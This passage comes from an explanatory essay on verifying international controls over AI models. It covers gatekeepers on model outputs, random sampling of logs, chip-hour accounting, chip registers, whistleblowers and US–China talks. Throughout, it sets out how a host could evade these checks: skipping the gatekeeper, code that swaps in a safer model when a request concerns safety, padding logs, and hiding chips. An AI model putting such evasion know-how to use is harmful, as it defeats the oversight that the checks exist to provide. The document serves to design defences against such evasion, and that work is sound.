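Neither side can provide a trusted data centre alone. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting state supplies and operates the computers, while the host controls everything around them. The host searches people as they leave, blocks cables and radio signals, and limits how much information gets out. This arrangement lets the inspecting state trust the result and lets the host keep its weights from leaving. The centre can be small because it repeats only a sample of the work.

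The required sample is surprisingly small too. If a fraction *p* of the logged outputs skipped the gatekeeper, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the host bypassed the gatekeeper for 0.1 per cent of settings, 3,000 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bypass. For the power grid's 105,120 settings a year, that would mean about 105 bypasses and about eight checks a day. If the host bypassed the gatekeeper only once in the year, the same number of checks would have about a 3 per cent chance of finding it. To be sure of catching a single catastrophic setting, the inspecting state would have to repeat the gatekeeper's check on every entry.

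This might be practical for a gatekeeper that only checks proofs, because the trusted data centre wouldn't have to run the model. It could take the action and its proof from the log, run the proof checker and see whether the action should have gone out. The host wouldn't have to send its weights to the data centre, and a proof checker gives the same answer every time, so there would be no disputes over numerical differences.

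If an operator skips the gatekeeper and sends the grid a setting that the gatekeeper would have allowed, the setting will pass when the data centre repeats the check. The 95 per cent figure therefore applies only to outputs that the gatekeeper would have refused. This gap may be acceptable, since those are the dangerous outputs, but the inspecting state would not learn that a working bypass existed until somebody used it for something the gatekeeper prohibits.

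Re-running the model is harder, because the same request can produce different answers on different hardware. Baker and colleagues think engineers can control this with little overhead when a model is answering requests rather than being trained. They worry more about dishonest code. A host might submit software that switches to a safer model whenever a request concerns safety, and the data centre would reproduce the safer answer. To catch this, somebody has to examine the code as well as repeat the results. Baker and colleagues list several methods but warn that there may be attacks nobody has thought of.

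### Outputs that never reach the log

A random sample can't include an output that the host never logged, so the inspecting state needs separate evidence that the log is complete. A monitor on the outgoing line provides some of that evidence. Every message that leaves should have a log entry, and any that doesn't is a violation or at least needs an explanation. This check covers only messages sent over the monitored line.

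The other evidence comes from chip time. Inspectors can measure how long the chips at a site were active, for example with tamper-evident electricity meters, and compare this with the time the logged work should have taken. If the log explains nearly all of it, there is little left for secret work. In the simplest of Baker and colleagues' three methods, the time that the log explains is

> chip-hours explained = logged operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

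*Utilisation* is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, the hardware and the skill of the engineers.

A site with 1,000 chips active all day uses 24,000 chip-hours. If the logged work would take 6,000 chip-hours at peak speed and inspectors assume 25 per cent utilisation, the log accounts for all 24,000. But if the host's engineers have secretly reached 30 per cent, the work took only 20,000 chip-hours. The remaining 4,000 would keep about 167 chips busy all day, enough to run 16 copies of a model without a gatekeeper if each copy needs ten chips.

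Inspectors can guard against this by assuming a high utilisation, as Baker and colleagues recommend. But if the inspectors assume 30 per cent and an honest host with less skilled engineers manages only 25, the host has 4,000 hours it can't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such a host improve its efficiency, but a rival may hesitate to do that.

A host can also pad the log by claiming work it never did or by counting the same work twice. The trusted data centre may therefore have to re-run the model after all, because otherwise the inspecting state can't tell how much chip time the logged answers took.

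Network taps might allow one more check. An inspector could send a cluster enough random data to fill most of its memory and then ask for it back. If the cluster returns the data correctly, it had little room for a second model at that moment. The cluster couldn't do much other work during the test. Baker and colleagues mention this check only as a possibility.

### Sites that nobody declared

All of this evidence comes from sites the host has declared. Scher and Thiergart think that looking for large buildings with unusual demands for power and cooling is an unreliable way to find undeclared ones. They estimate that 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 6 megawatts. About 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts, so a site of this size wouldn't stand out. A state could also build it underground or power it with something like a naval reactor.

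The 5,000-chip figure was chosen out of concern about training, which a host could split among perhaps 20 sites of that size. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. At the same rate, ten chips draw about 12 kilowatts, as much as 11 homes, which is too little for a satellite to detect.

The problem has probably become worse since their 2024 estimate. They cite a trend in which chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. After two years at that rate, computing that needed 6 megawatts would need about 2.3. Algorithms also improve. By their figures, a training run that took 10,000 chips in 2022 needed about 1,000 in 2024.

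Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track the chips themselves. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each one as it leaves and later ask the owner to produce a random selection. Baker and colleagues propose much the same scheme. Random checks detect large diversions well, but not small ones. If a host has 2 million registered chips and has hidden 5,000 of them, a random check of 3,000 is almost certain to include at least one hidden chip, but the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent if the host has hidden only ten.

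Chips sold before the register began are also a problem. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.5 to 2 million chips of one model, the H100, in 2024. Some of their owners would probably be hard to trace even in a cooperative country, and ten chips could easily disappear among those that are broken, resold or lost.

### People who might talk

The remaining layers depend on people, and states could set up these layers soonest. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (not including Microsoft's staff), 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. A violation would be hard to keep secret if that many people knew about it.

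For a whistleblower programme to work, employees need to know what their government has declared. An employee who sees a second cable won't know to report it unless she knows that the government declared only one. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read the relevant parts of the declaration in confidence. Inspectors would also meet employees regularly in person, so that attending a meeting didn't single anyone out. Rewards could encourage people to come forward, and Scher and Thiergart add guarantees of asylum for those who do.

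*Interviews* can work even on employees who don't want to talk. Inspectors ask several of them about the same events and look for contradictions. To protect the employees, Scher and Thiergart would hold the interviews in neutral places, and Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to an agreed list, which would also protect the host's secrets. How well this works depends on how well the employees can lie. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

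*National intelligence* needs no cooperation from the host. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But a state that relies on spies may be unable to show its evidence to anyone else. Scher and Thiergart think a powerful model at work in an economy or an army might be noticeable, but cyber operations and research into new AI would be harder to detect. Those two uses are among the ones a rival is likely to fear most.

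Training a frontier model takes hundreds of people, but copying one takes far fewer. A small, carefully chosen group could install an existing model on ten chips without the gatekeeper. Baker and colleagues expect the number of people who know about such work to fall further as AI takes over engineering. Human sources are therefore better evidence of whether the host has built a secret AI industry than of whether it has one secret copy.

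Still, a group that small has to use its copy to gain anything from it. Someone has to build the weapons the model designs, and officers have to carry out the military operations it plans. The more the host gains from the copy, the more people are likely to come across the results. But they may not know that an AI did the work, and they are even less likely to know that its gatekeeper was missing.

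### When the software changes

Even a complete account of every copy would go out of date with the next update. Scher and Thiergart note that developers already tend to change a model after outside testers see it and before releasing it. They suggest keeping a signed history of every version, which could also show whether a new model is a slightly altered version of an old one. They expect this to take one to three years to develop.

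Each new gatekeeper needs a new proof and a new fingerprint, and every site and the trusted data centre have to install it. Gatekeepers could change often. The world model of a power grid changes whenever the operator adds a line or retires a generator, and if that model is part of the gatekeeper, the fingerprint changes too.

A new model does not invalidate a runtime proof, but much of the other evidence has to be updated. The trusted data centre needs the new weights if it re-runs the model. The chip-time calculation needs a new estimate of utilisation. If inspectors identify work by its pattern of power use, they need to see the code again to record the new pattern. If the new model is more capable, they may also have to test the containment again.

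A treaty could ask the host to report each change, along with the old and new fingerprints and the new proof certificate. Running a proof checker is quick, but reviewing a changed specification might take days or weeks. The host would not want to wait that long to repair a dangerous flaw.

One solution is to let the host install a new gatekeeper at once, and notify the inspecting state afterwards, if it can prove that the new gatekeeper permits only actions that the old one also permitted. This would be safe as long as the backup controller can cope with more refusals. Any change that permits something new would have to wait until the inspecting state has had time to object. The inspecting state probably shouldn't have a veto, because it could use one to hold back the host's technology, just as it could by withholding a chip licence.

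Access is harder because inspectors would need to visit at short notice, compare the installed software with the declared version and read at least some of the code. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see secret code could live at the site and have limited contact with home for a while. If AI keeps advancing quickly, those secrets might be obsolete within months or a couple of years.

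Checks would often fail for no clear reason, so the treaty would also have to specify what happens when they do. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, then moving to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of some computers and finally partial penalties. A host could use the early steps to stall, but without them any faulty meter could cause a diplomatic crisis.

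### Where governments stand

The United States and China have not agreed to anything of this kind. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. 24 Chasa's *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, citing Chinese state radio, reports that the two sides discussed technological risks and global governance, and that China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Later that year, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Xi and Donald Trump agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments.

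At a second summit in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold regular exchanges about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a separate channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House calls the exchanges the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Its announcement gave no date for opening the channel and did not specify which incidents would qualify or what information the two countries would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

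China's public statements were friendly but general. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the foreign ministry as saying that all parties can "strengthen exchanges, discuss in-depth and seek consensus". Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an important pathway and said that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. In these statements, the ministry neither proposed inspections nor ruled them out. China's preference for the UN might make it more willing to accept international inspectors than American ones, but that is a guess.

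In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expects the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such an exchange could eventually help them agree on what a gatekeeper should prevent, but it wouldn't let either side check what the other is running.

The incident channel is closer to verification, because Scher and Thiergart see shared incident reporting as a way to build trust without revealing much. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents. Declaring every running copy would require much stronger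 rules, since a government can't declare copies its companies haven't told it about.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can bear. Competition over chips is a large part of the difficulty. Scher and Thiergart recommend export controls partly because they concentrate chips in fewer countries, where inspectors can count them more easily, but China complained about American restrictions in Geneva. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested in May that the two governments keep chip exports out of the AI talks to create a better atmosphere. That may be good advice for a first meeting, but negotiators would have to return to the subject for a treaty that tracks AI chips.
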